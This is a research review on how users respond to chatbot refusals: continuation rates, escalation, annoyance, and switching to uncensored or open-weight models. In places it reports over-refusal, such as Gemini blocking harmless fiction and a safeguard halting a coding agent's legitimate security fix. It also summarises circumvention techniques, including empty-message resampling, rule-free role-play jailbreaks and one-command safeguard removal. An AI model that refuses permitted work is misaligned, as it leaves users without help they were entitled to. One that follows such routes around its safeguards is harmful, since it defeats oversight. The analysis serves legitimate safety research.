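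| Model and conversations | Would have continued after an answer | Continued after a refusal | Difference in points (95% margin) | Proportionate fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 33.9% | 16.5% | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) | 51% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 27.5% | 14.1% | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) | 49% |
| Vicuna-33b | 29.6% | 17.7% | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) | 40% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 31.1% | 21.3% | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) | 32% |
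| GPT-4o, general traffic | 18.1% | 10.5% | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) | 42% |
| Vicuna-13b | 29.6% | 22.5% | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) | 24% |
| GPT-4o, risky requests | 10.0% | 7.1% | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) | 29% |

In these cases, between a quarter and a half of the people who would have continued stopped because of the refusal. The two GPT-4o results are also more alike when compared as proportions. Kireyev notes that a refusal reduced continued use 2.6 times as much in general traffic as in the sample of risky requests, and concludes that the effect depends partly on who the users are. That may be true, but only 10% of the people in the risky sample would have continued without a refusal, so there were fewer people whom a refusal could stop.

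The six unclear cases don't show that refusals leave users unaffected. For GPT-4.1 mini, fewer than about 2% of those users would have sent another message even after an answer, so a refusal could hardly reduce the number. The estimate of −0.2 points is therefore not good evidence of no effect, despite its very narrow margin of error. For GPT-4o mini on risky requests, the estimate was −4.9 points, with a margin of error from −11.5 to +1.8. The only sizeable positive estimate, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, has an even wider margin because many of the conversations came from the same persistent users.

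The estimates for individual models are also rough, and the direction of the effect is much better established than its size. When Kireyev used only closely matched pairs, the estimated fall was 31 points instead of 17 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and 4 points instead of 10 for the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. When a different AI judge labelled the refusals, the effect for Vicuna-13b was no longer statistically significant.

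A more awkward problem is that a user who stops replying may not have left. In the three largest samples, both conversations came from the same internet address in around 80% of the matched pairs, which usually means that one person sent nearly the same message twice. In one pair, a user pasted the same jailbreak prompt into both conversations, abandoned the one in which the model refused and continued the one in which it complied. The ten *Encanto* requests very likely also came from one person who kept starting again. Kireyev's outcome counts each abandoned attempt as a lost user, even if that user returns a minute later.

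Kireyev repeated the matching using only pairs from different users, and the effects for both versions of GPT-4 Turbo were at least as large as before, so they don't come only from comparing people with themselves. But this check can't detect whether someone opened a new chat after the refusal. Some of what the study measures as leaving must be people retrying in a new chat, possibly to get round the refusal.

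### What did the people who stayed do?

Kireyev used an AI judge to sort 3,046 messages that users sent straight after a refusal and 2,000 that users sent after an answer. The table leaves out empty messages, which made up 13.0% of messages after a refusal and 0.7% of messages after an answer.

| User's next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats, rephrases or refines the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
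| Escalates to jailbreak-style tactics | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Starts a new topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complains about the reply | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanks, goodbyes or small talk | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Other | 1.5% | 0.8% |

After an answer, the first row includes ordinary follow-ups, such as asking the chatbot to make a story longer, but after a refusal it consists of further attempts to get what the chatbot had refused to provide. The row therefore doesn't show that refusals make people less persistent. The jailbreak-style tactics included asking the chatbot to play a character without rules, manipulating it and threatening it.

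Escalation was three times as common after a refusal, but refusals may not have caused all of the difference. The shares cover only people who continued the conversation. If a refusal drives away casual users, determined users will make up a larger share of those who remain, even if none of them behaves differently. The two groups had also made different requests. Someone who opened with a jailbreak was probably more likely both to be refused and to try another jailbreak afterwards.

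To see how much this matters, suppose that 100 people get a refusal from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, that they continue at the rates in the earlier table, and that those who continue behave like Kireyev's users as a whole. The example ignores empty messages, which were rare with this model.

| Out of 100 users | If the model had answered | After a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | 72 | 86 |
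| Repeat, rephrase or refine the request | 23 | 8 |
| Escalate | 2 | 3 |
| Do something else | 3 | 3 |

Before rounding, the number who escalate rises from 1.8 to 2.7, so 100 refusals produce about one extra attempt to trick the chatbot. Even that may be an overestimate, because the 6.5% escalation rate comes from people whose requests the model answered, and people who make requests it refuses may be more likely to escalate anyway. If 10% of them would have escalated after an answer, the refusals would have added no attempts.

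The larger change is that about 13 more people stop. The safeguard has worked if they dropped a harmful request, but it has let down anyone whose request was harmless. If just two of them took a harmful request to a less restricted chatbot, or tried a cleverer prompt in a new chat, that would outweigh the measured rise in escalation. Researchers can't tell how many did from logs of single conversations.

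An attempt to get round a refusal may also fail. In the earlier formula for people who escape a safeguard, c includes only successful escapes, weighted by the harm they do, and Kireyev didn't measure how often escalation worked. Kireyev did find, in a spot check, that users often succeeded by sending an empty message. This makes the chatbot reply again, and since its replies are partly random, the new one may contain what it has just refused to provide. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty, compared with at most 5.5% in any other case.

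These users also help to explain the positive estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The estimate from closely matched pairs was 7.0 points, but when Kireyev used only pairs from different users, it fell to 1.9, which is not distinguishable from zero. Sending an empty message takes almost no effort and no skill, so a person doesn't have to be angry or especially determined to do it. Drivers silenced the seat belt buzzer in a similarly easy way, by tying a knot in the belt.

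### How annoying are refusals?

In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, an early study of annoyance, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate different ways a chatbot might turn down a request. One experiment covered things the chatbot couldn't do, and the other covered things its rules didn't allow. Participants found brief denials without a reason the most frustrating and least useful. They generally liked replies that diverted them to something else.

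*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that also varied the user's motive. In it, 480 Americans each judged eight replies. Each request was neutral on its face but came with a harmless or malicious motive for the participant to adopt. For example, someone asking how to light a fire without matches might be preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence.

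The replies came in five styles: a direct refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance, and a full answer. Partially compliant replies left out the actionable details without telling the user. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Style of reply | Frustration | Satisfaction | Willingness to use the chatbot again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
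| Full answer | 2.3 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Partial compliance | 3.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Redirection | 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Refusal with explanation | 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Direct refusal | 5.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

Users disliked partial compliance less than any other way of withholding information. It lowered satisfaction by 1.4 points compared with a full answer, while a direct refusal lowered it by 3.5. Explaining a refusal helped a little, but Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* that explanations made people more satisfied only when refusals were infrequent.

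In Zheng and colleagues' main analysis, users' motives explained almost none of the variation in frustration, satisfaction or willingness to return, whereas how well the reply matched their expectations explained a great deal. The analysis may understate the effect of motive, because motive could influence expectations. Zheng and colleagues also report that people with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals, but they base this on separate regression terms that must be added together to be interpreted. The combined terms imply the reverse for direct refusals, with satisfaction about 0.7 points lower among people with harmless motives, and almost no difference for partial compliance.

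People plausibly mind a refusal more when they have done nothing wrong. However, the chatbot that refused participants' harmless requests also answered their malicious ones, which may itself have annoyed them. All the participants were also playing roles, so a refusal did not disrupt any real plans of those pretending to be blackmailers.

The requests were also very mild. They included "How do vaccines work?" and a question about the benefits of a balanced diet. The ratings are therefore better evidence about over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request, than about refusals of dangerous requests.

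Partial compliance might reduce circumvention as well as annoyance. According to Hedlund's conditions, people respond only to safeguards they notice, and Zheng and colleagues' participants rated partial compliance as much closer to a full answer than to a refusal. But someone who asks how much of a sedative is dangerous with alcohol, and gets a vague answer that looks complete, may not realise that they need to ask a pharmacist. The study measured only ratings of single replies, so it can't show whether people would have retried or escalated less.

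### Votes against refusals

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied people who had asked their own questions. On the website Chatbot Arena, users see replies from two models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch trained a classifier to recognise refusals and applied it to 49,938 of these comparisons.

Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, while refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time overall and only 4% when paired with an ordinary answer. Ethical refusals did better when the request was clearly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when they were longer and addressed what the user had asked.

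Answers with an ethical disclaimer won 38% of the time, slightly more than ordinary answers, so voters apparently tolerated some moralising as long as they also got what they had asked for. Refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to live data, won 16% of the time, twice as often as ethical ones. Pasch suggests that ethical refusals feel like a judgement on the user, which would fit reactance. A simpler possibility is that a technical refusal is sometimes the better response, for example when someone asks for today's gold price and the other model makes up a number.

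A vote is also a weak measure of annoyance. Voters could see the answer that one model had refused to give, and could choose it without any extra effort. An ordinary user sees only the refusal and has to decide whether an answer is worth another attempt.

Refusals may account for little of the dissatisfaction with chatbots overall. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for signs of approval and disapproval in the two collections of logs that Kireyev used. Refusals made up less than 3% of replies, and were about as common before negative feedback as before positive feedback or in a random sample. This is consistent with Kireyev's findings, since users who leave without replying give no feedback. Liu and colleagues may also have missed many refusals. They identified refusals by grouping similar replies, and estimated a rate of about 2.5% in LMSYS-Chat-1M.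 Kireyev used an AI judge, and found a rate of at least 6% for every LMSYS model with a reported rate.

Kireyev's study offers a hint that annoyed users are more likely to leave. With the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals reduced the chance of another message by 16.6 percentage points and long ones by 9.6. This would be expected if curt refusals annoy people more, as Wester and colleagues found. However, the margins of error overlap, and the model may have refused some kinds of request more curtly than others.

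### Would people react the same way today?

Kireyev's logs end in mid-2025, and several of the clearest effects involve models from 2023. The logs come from free research sites, which attract enthusiasts and testers. These users may leave more readily than someone with a paid account and months of saved conversations, or may be more likely to try a jailbreak for fun. Kireyev warns against applying the figures to consumer products and recommends that companies use the method on their own logs.

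The method also works badly for the strictest chatbots. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky requests, many of them so predictably that there were few comparable answers. Kireyev's estimates therefore apply mainly to borderline requests, which a model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses. They are much less informative about requests that a model always refuses, which are often the ones where a safeguard matters most.

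Looking only at the user's next message also leaves out a lot. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for mental health support, treats a refusal as part of a whole interaction. Someone in distress may keep talking after a refusal but confide less, and would appear unaffected on Kireyev's outcome measure.

Chatbots have also changed how they refuse. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 this had fallen to 0–4%. Across all models, 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason, and 39% supplied safer information or help instead.

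Only 4% of replies partly complied. Li and colleagues counted a reply as partial compliance only if it delivered a recognisable part of what the user requested, so they probably classed as safer alternatives some replies that Zheng and colleagues would call partial compliance. Offering an alternative should make refusals less annoying, judging by the earlier experiments, but more moralising and fewer apologies could make them more so. Li and colleagues analysed only the models' replies, not users' reactions, so it isn't clear which change matters more.

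## Who tries to get round chatbot safeguards, and why?

Roughly a quarter of regular chatbot users in Britain say they have tried to get an answer a chatbot had refused to give. Their reasons include fun, curiosity about the chatbot's limits and wanting the information. A much smaller group of enthusiasts invents and shares jailbreaks, and some people use them to hurt others. Safeguards that users liked more would remove only some of these motives. There is little sign, though, that stricter safeguards have provoked ordinary users into trying harder to get round them.

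Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week in mid-2024. Of the 834 who said whether a chatbot had ever refused them something, 351 said yes. About two thirds of those 351, or 28% of the 834, had tried to get the chatbot to produce what it had refused. About 32% of the men in the survey and 16% of the women had done so, but when Grosse and Ebert considered sex, age, education and technical confidence together, they found that none was a reliable predictor.

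Grosse and Ebert call all of this jailbreaking, even politely rephrasing a question. Rephrasing was much more common than trickery in Kireyev's chat logs, so the share of users who have ever tried to trick a chatbot is probably well below 28%.

### Where jailbreakers meet

At first, very few people invented jailbreaks. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews, held in the two months after ChatGPT's release, with 28 people who attacked language models. They included research scientists, an artist and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. One participant thought that at most a dozen people on Twitter were really active, and compared their group chats to improvised comedy, in which everyone keeps adding to the same idea. Others met on Reddit, Discord and Slack.

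In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from December 2022 to December 2023 and traced them to 803 accounts on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. The 131 "jailbreak communities" they report are clusters of similarly worded prompts, not groups of people. About nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine prompts, and each of these small clusters came from an average of two accounts over 42 days.

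Of the 803 accounts, 79% shared only one jailbreak, and Shen and colleagues concluded that most contributors were amateurs. That may be right, but most people who post on Reddit post very little about anything. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) covers 89,346 people who posted on the site's main ChatGPT forum, and they made a median of one post each. The 28 accounts that kept refining jailbreaks for over 100 days are more distinctive. They shared an average of nine each, so if there was little duplication, 3% of the accounts produced about 18% of the prompts. The most prolific account, on Discord, shared 36 over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models.

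Reddit's forum for getting round chatbot safeguards, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, had about 13,500 members in 2023, but Shen and colleagues found jailbreaks from only 183 accounts there. Most members seem to have come to read or copy other people's jailbreaks.

### From open forums to paid services

r/ChatGPTJailbreak had over 229,000 users when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). That was about 17 times as many as in 2023. The number of people inventing jailbreaks may have grown much less, since posts on the main ChatGPT forum didn't rise with the number of subscribers.

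Members of a Reddit forum exchanged ways to make Google's Gemini put women from ordinary photographs into bikinis, The Star (2025) reported. The magazine WIRED investigated and told Reddit about one such request and the fake image another member had made in response. Reddit removed both and banned the forum under its "don't break the site" rule, according to Briefly's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis*.

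Many members moved to Discord, where outsiders can see less. Some jailbreakers already preferred it for that reason. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking others not to post their prompts on public sites, in case the developers noticed them. One cluster of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Banning a public forum could therefore make jailbreaking harder to study without reducing it much, although it probably also makes jailbreaks harder for casual users to find.

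Some sellers now offer jailbreaks as a service. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes a subscription chatbot marketed to cybercriminals in 2026. Security researchers found that the service resold jailbroken access to Grok, a mainstream model. Buyers don't have to join a community, learn a technique or be interested in how language models work.

### What earns status, and how members justify themselves

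Participants in Inie and colleagues' study gained attention by getting a model to produce something new or funny. About 100,000 people saw one participant's post, in which ChatGPT rewrote a rap song in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*. Many participants were careful to give credit, and one interrupted the interview to explain that most of the examples in a well-known blog post were other people's work. On one website that Shen and colleagues studied, users voted on how well each jailbreak worked.

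People who teach others also get attention in groups with much worse aims. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examines forums where people make sexual images of others without their consent. Posts that shared resources got an average of 1.75 responses, more than any other kind. Members responded to only 42% of requests for an image and fulfilled only 0.4%. Of 71 people who began making images, 40 had previously interacted with members who taught or shared resources. Someone in such a forum can gain standing by helping others do harm, even without making images themselves.

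Participants in Inie and colleagues' study justified their attacks partly as a public service. One wanted to show that the head of OpenAI did not have AI under control, and another wanted developers to learn that some applications are too easy to attack and shouldn't be built. Some also doubted that offensive text does much harm. One asked "who cares, right?" if a private chatbot is rude to the person who provoked it, but saw the problem with a social media chatbot that people could trick into insulting others.

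This defence works for a private conversation, but not for a published jailbreak, which anyone can copy for any purpose. Only one participant recalled getting a complaint about this, from someone who thought publicising jailbreaks encouraged people to use them.

People who reject a company's rules may still have rules of their own. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) found that users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, shared ways round its restrictions while telling each other not to use the faces of dead people or of celebrities who hadn't consented. Such norms might restrain some users, but the members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak who traded bikini images evidently either ignored these norms or didn't accept them.

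### Which motives could a better-liked safeguard remove?

Curiosity and play were the main motives in Inie and colleagues' interviews. One participant would wonder whether a model would do something, then spend an hour or two in "a sort of a trance state of trial and error". Others played games with a fixed goal, and one challenged friends and family to join in. Some participants were professionals whose employers paid them to find weaknesses, and at least one hoped to be hired for that work.

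None of the participants said they wanted to harm anyone, but this is weak evidence of how common that motive is. Inie and colleagues recruited people who shared their attacks openly, and they defined the activity as one done without malice. They also interviewed people only weeks after ChatGPT appeared, when its novelty alone must have attracted many users.

Grosse and Ebert's survey has a broader sample but less detail. Of the 231 people who had tried to get round a refusal, 129 wanted to test the chatbot's limits, 121 did it for entertainment and 120 wanted specific information. Some gave more than one reason. Those who wanted information could include a nurse checking a dangerous dose and someone planning a poisoning. The questionnaire had no separate option for either, and few people would admit to planning a poisoning.

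Two people wrote in reasons that suggest safeguards had blocked legitimate work. One was writing a book and needed help with a gory scene, and the other said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Sora users also complained that the system blocked innocent videos without explanation, and some demanded that the company drop all its restrictions. It is hard to tell whether such people object to being controlled, which would fit reactance, or are just annoyed at losing a video.

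The table gives a rough judgement on each motive. A "better-liked safeguard" is one that refuses fewer harmless requests, explains its refusals and offers what help it can.

| Motive | Would a better-liked safeguard remove it? |
| --- | --- |
| Curiosity | Partly, if the developer explains what the model won't do and why |
| Play | No, because the game needs an obstacle |
| Status | No, and a safeguard that is harder to beat may earn the winner more |
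| Paid testing | No, and developers need it to continue |
| Blocked legitimate work | Mostly, since these users would have no reason to get round it |
| Objection to control | Partly, but not for people who reject any restriction |
| Intent to harm | No, because these users want exactly what it should block |

A better-liked safeguard would therefore help most with people who get round safeguards because their legitimate work is blocked. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 111 of the 231 people (48%) didn't say they were looking for specific information. Nearly all of them must have been playing or testing limits, so they would probably have kept trying to get round the safeguards even if the chatbot had never refused a legitimate question.

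The safeguard would also do little to stop people who intend harm. It might make them easier to spot, because they would account for a larger share of jailbreak attempts if novelists and nurses no longer needed jailbreaks. Developers would still have to tell them apart from the players, which Grosse and Ebert expect to be difficult.

### Did users escalate when chatbots became stricter?

People often describe jailbreaking as an arms race in which developers tighten a safeguard, users respond with more aggressive or elaborate attacks, and developers tighten it again. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) looked for signs of this in 2.2 million conversations from six public collections.

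Creo and colleagues used software to score the conversations from 0 to 1 for toxicity, meaning abusive, obscene or other offensive language. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the user's messages scored above 0.5, and as a successful attempt if the chatbot's replies did too. About 5% of the conversations were attempts by this definition. The researchers then compared attempts with ordinary chats in a sample of 103,981 conversations, using 12 measures that included length, range of vocabulary and readability.

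Attempts to get round safeguards were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations. Of 36 comparisons, 33 showed negligible differences and three showed small ones. The largest difference was in length. A randomly chosen message from a successful attempt would be longer than one from an ordinary chat about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

Creo and colleagues looked at changes over time in WildChat, one of the collections in Kireyev's study. In June 2023 the chatbot's replies became less toxic, probably because OpenAI had updated its models, and they mostly stayed that way. Users' messages remained about as toxic and complex as before. This is evidence against simple escalation, in which the update would have provoked users in general to write more toxic or more complex messages.

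This evidence is fairly weak, however. Month-to-month changes in users' toxicity had a standard deviation of 0.18, compared with a June drop of 0.22 in the chatbot's toxicity on the same scale, so a modest reaction could easily have gone unnoticed. Some frustrated users may also have left, which would hide an increase among those who stayed. And if the new model wrote more politely without refusing more requests, users had little to react to.

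Defining a jailbreak by toxicity causes a more basic problem. It counts someone who swears at a chatbot while working on a spreadsheet as a jailbreaker, but not someone who politely tricks it into writing malware. If many of the supposed attempts are just rude or explicit conversations, it isn't surprising that they are no more complex than other chats. Creo and colleagues chose this definition because intent is hard to measure, but it makes their result better evidence about offensive language than about attempts to get round safeguards.

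Creo and colleagues found similar complexity in three collections of conversations from what they call specialised jailbreaking communities. Two come from red-teaming events at DEF CON, a hacker conference, and the third from a website where people shared their wildest ChatGPT conversations. The researchers read a sample and found that most of the conversations in it weren't jailbreak attempts. None of the collections comes from the Reddit and Discord groups that Shen and colleagues studied.

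Shen and colleagues collected prompts that people had posted as jailbreaks and found more evidence of an arms race. These prompts were on average 1.5 times as long as other shared prompts and grew longer during 2023. Their length peaked in June, September and November, when OpenAI released ChatGPT updates with stronger safeguards. After the November update, about 71% of the jailbreaks the researchers tested worked less than a tenth of the time, so people who wanted to keep using them had good reason to revise them.

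Three peaks in one year are weak evidence, but the two studies are compatible, because a few dozen persistent enthusiasts could have been rewriting their prompts after each update while the average user changed nothing. Those enthusiasts would still matter, because other people can copy what they publish.

### Does the safeguard cause the attempts?

Counting jailbreaks can't show whether safeguards provoke them, because without a safeguard there would be nothing to jailbreak. Suppose 50 of a chatbot's users want something harmful. If the chatbot has no safeguard, all 50 ask once and get it, and nobody attempts a jailbreak. If it refuses, perhaps 30 of them try to get round the refusal and 10 succeed. Jailbreak attempts have risen from zero to 30, all by people who already wanted something harmful, but harmful answers have fallen from 50 to 10.

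Suppose the refusal also attracts 20 people who would never otherwise have asked, and five succeed. The safeguard caused these attempts, but there are still only 15 harmful answers instead of 50. To do more harm than good, the safeguard would have to attract many more people, or lead someone to publish a jailbreak that many others use.

The interviews make it likely that safeguards attract some people, because getting past them is part of the fun. Among the participants interviewed by Inie and colleagues, the most common metaphor for a model was a fortress, with walls to get over and guards to get past. But the people who did this for fun mostly had silly targets, such as getting a model to explain how to raise the dead, so they may account for many attempts but little direct harm.

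Grosse and Ebert's survey can't separate the two explanations. They asked about jailbreaking only if someone had already met a refusal, so they had no comparison group. Some of these people had probably gone looking for a refusal, since anyone who wants to test a chatbot's limits has to find one first.

To test whether safeguards provoke people into asking for forbidden things, a developer could randomly give some users a stricter version of the same model and follow each person across all their chats for several weeks. The developer should count how many people start asking for such things, not how many jailbreaks they attempt. If people already wanted them, about the same share of each group should start asking. If the stricter version provokes people, a larger share of its users should start, perhaps even on subjects where the two versions behave identically. To avoid giving out dangerous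 answers, the developer could vary the strictness only for borderline requests, such as violent fiction. A weaker alternative would be to introduce the stricter version in different countries at different times, much as Cohen and Einav compared states that passed seat belt laws in different years.

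## Do restricted users move to AI products with fewer safeguards?

Some restricted users move to AI products with fewer safeguards, particularly people who work in computer security. But the AI evidence consists mostly of individual cases, complaints and counts of available models, so we can't tell from it what share of users switch. The best measurements of switching come from American laws that require age checks on pornography sites. People kept up about four fifths of the time they had spent on the affected sites, either on the same sites or on rivals that ignored the law.

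Users leaving for a product with fewer safeguards matters more than users complaining, because those who leave also lose the first product's other safeguards. The provider may not notice, since its own figures improve. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 harmful requests a month, and a new filter cuts this to 400. If users take 500 of the other 600 to a product that answers them, the provider sees a fall of 60%, but the total across both products falls by only 10%.

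### Age checks on pornography sites

In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring pornography sites to check that visitors were adults, and many other states followed. Pornhub, the largest site, checked ages in Louisiana but blocked visitors from nearly all the other states with such laws. XVideos, a large rival based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws.

In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) used Google search data to study how people responded to age-verification laws. They compared searches in each state that had a law with an estimate of what searches would have been without it, based on trends in states that had no such law at the time. They registered their hypotheses and main method in advance, which left them less room to pick a convenient result.

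Over the three months after the laws took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than expected and searches for XVideos were 48% higher. Searches for VPNs, which let people appear to be somewhere else, were 24% higher. Pornhub had started with about three times as many searches as XVideos, so its fall was larger than XVideos's rise. Out of 300 searches for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos, the laws would have removed 153 and added 48. The net fall of 105 is about two thirds of the fall in Pornhub searches alone.

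Even that is probably too high. Google uses internet addresses to work out where people are, so someone in Texas who searches for Pornhub through a VPN in California is missing from the Texas figures and looks like someone who has given up.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided this problem by using browsing records from about 550,000 Americans who let the market research company Comscore track their devices. Comscore knows where its panel members live even when they use a VPN. Brown and colleagues measured how people's time on adult sites changed after Pornhub blocked their state, and compared this with the change over the same weeks in states where Pornhub was still available.

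The table shows what happened to time spent on the 25 most popular sites in the second month after a block. The last column covers only sites that complied by checking ages or blocking visitors, and adds up to 101 because of rounding.

| What happened to the time | Per 100 hours on all 25 sites | Per 100 hours on complying sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Was already on sites that ignored the law | 50 | – |
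| Continued on complying sites, probably through VPNs | 30 | 59 |
| Moved to sites that ignored the law | 10 | 21 |
| Stopped | 10 | 21 |

In the earlier formula for people who escape a safeguard, c would be about 0.8 for the complying sites if every hour does equal harm. Those sites' figures alone would have been misleading, because users spent 41% less time on them, but half of the lost time reappeared on sites that ignored the law.

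About three times as much viewing time stayed on complying sites as moved elsewhere, so people mostly kept using the same product when they could easily get round the block. Almost all the viewing time that moved went to XVideos and its sister site, XNXX. Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to obscure sites, though critics of the laws had feared one.

The Comscore figures exclude private browsing, and 87% of the devices were desktop computers, although most people watch pornography on their phones. Brown and colleagues also inferred VPN use from continued visits. The most important limit is that the panel contains only adults, while the laws aim to protect children. Young adults cut back less than people aged 25 to 44, but households with children cut back more than those without, so it isn't clear how teenagers responded.

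### How similar is the choice for chatbot users?

Most chatbot users have much less reason to leave than Pornhub's users did, because a refusal takes away one answer, while Pornhub's block took away the whole product. An age limit on a companion app, which offers a chatbot as a friend or partner, would be a closer parallel to the block, because it completely shuts out the people it affects.

Chatbot users can also take a refused request to another product and keep using their usual chatbot for everything else. Its safeguards still cover most of their requests, but not what may be the riskiest ones. A provider that counted only closed accounts would miss this displacement.

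On the other hand, a VPN reliably gets round a location block, while rewording a request or trying a jailbreak often fails. If people switch to a rival mainly when they can't get round a restriction, a chatbot safeguard that is hard to beat could lead more people to switch than Pornhub's block did. How many people leave will also depend on the alternatives. XVideos was free and offered much the same thing as Pornhub, but a less restricted AI model may give worse answers or need an expensive computer.

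### Models with their safeguards removed

Anyone who wants a model that rarely refuses can now find one easily. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. These models were published between January 2024 and March 2026. Some makers had retrained a model to comply, while others had suppressed the internal signal that leads it to refuse. Other people had republished these models in 8,164 compressed versions, many of which can run on a home computer.

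Making such models used to require some expertise. In November 2025 a tool called Heretic reduced the work to a single command, and the number of new models rose from about 89 to about 338 a month. Users don't need their own hardware either, because Venice.ai sells access to an uncensored model that it commissioned, alongside mainstream ones such as Gemini.

These figures measure the supply of models on Hugging Face, not how many people use them. The researchers also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, which is slightly closer to a measure of demand. They classified 25% of these as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers had designed them for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. But the applications had only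 about 11,600 stars in total, or seven each on average. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again, so most of the applications probably have few users.

The developers may not all have been trying to escape refusals. About 16% of the applications process documents, a task that mainstream models seldom refuse. Thirty percent use a family of models called Dolphin. 10a Labs thinks Dolphin is popular mainly because people can install it with one command through Ollama, a program for running models on their own computers. Some developers may have picked it for convenience and got a model without safeguards by accident.

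The growth in applications began in mid-2025, before Heretic existed, and coincided with improvements to Ollama. Ease of installation therefore seems to matter more than the number of models available. Open-weight models were also improving at the same time, so we can't infer from the growth how many people left mainstream products because of their safeguards.

### Security workers who switched

The best-documented case of a switch is Hugging Face's. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into its systems, and its security team used other AI agents to analyse the attack, which involved more than 17,000 actions according to SC Media. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the team first tried leading commercial models. The analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker.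 The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack.

This is strong evidence that safeguards caused a switch, since the same team tried the restricted models first and moved mid-task. But Hugging Face is not a typical user. It had the staff and computers to run a large model at short notice, and its business depends on people using open models. It also said that switching had a second advantage, because no stolen passwords or data about the attacker left its systems. After this experience, it might choose an open model for similar work even if the commercial ones stopped refusing.

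In techtipsy's blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior product engineer describes a smaller case. The engineer asked Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, to look for easy security improvements in a product they were working on. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but a safeguard stopped it before it finished the work. Anthropic lets security workers apply for an exemption, but the engineer objected to waiting several working days, sending in identity documents and giving up some control over how long Anthropic kept their data, with no guarantee of approval. They turned instead to open-weight models hosted in the European Union, including GLM 5.3, which confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the result.

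The engineer's reasons combine effort, privacy and something like reactance. They resented having to ask permission to protect their own service, and pointed out that nobody has to apply to buy a kitchen knife. A quicker application process would address only some of these reasons. The post is one angry person's account, so it can't show how common such switches are, but it suggests that the alternative was good enough to do the job.

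Hugging Face and the engineer both report using an ordinary open-weight model that would do security work. Neither reports using a model with its safeguards removed, so a count of uncensored models would miss both cases. Their switch resembles the move from Pornhub to XVideos.

The engineer had started the security check only half seriously, and a less determined developer might have left the flaw unfixed when the safeguard blocked the work. Getting people to stop is a success for pornography laws, but when the blocked work is a security repair, stopping may do more harm than switching to another AI product.

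### Complaints and announced departures

In late August 2026, Google reportedly tightened the filters in its Gemini app without announcing it. Users complained that the app blocked harmless fiction and even a question about converting a document to Markdown, a text format. The app's rating in Google's Play Store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed, according to The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026).

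The fall in the rating is a sign of annoyance, but it doesn't show how many users left. People can post a one-star review and keep using the app, and others may leave without posting anything. Reports about professionals have the same problem. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) describes security researchers leaving restrictive American models for open ones, some of them Chinese, and Bianco's *The safety penalty* (2026) argues that restrictions hamper security teams while they are responding to attacks. Estimating the share who leave would also require knowing how many people met the same restrictions and stayed.

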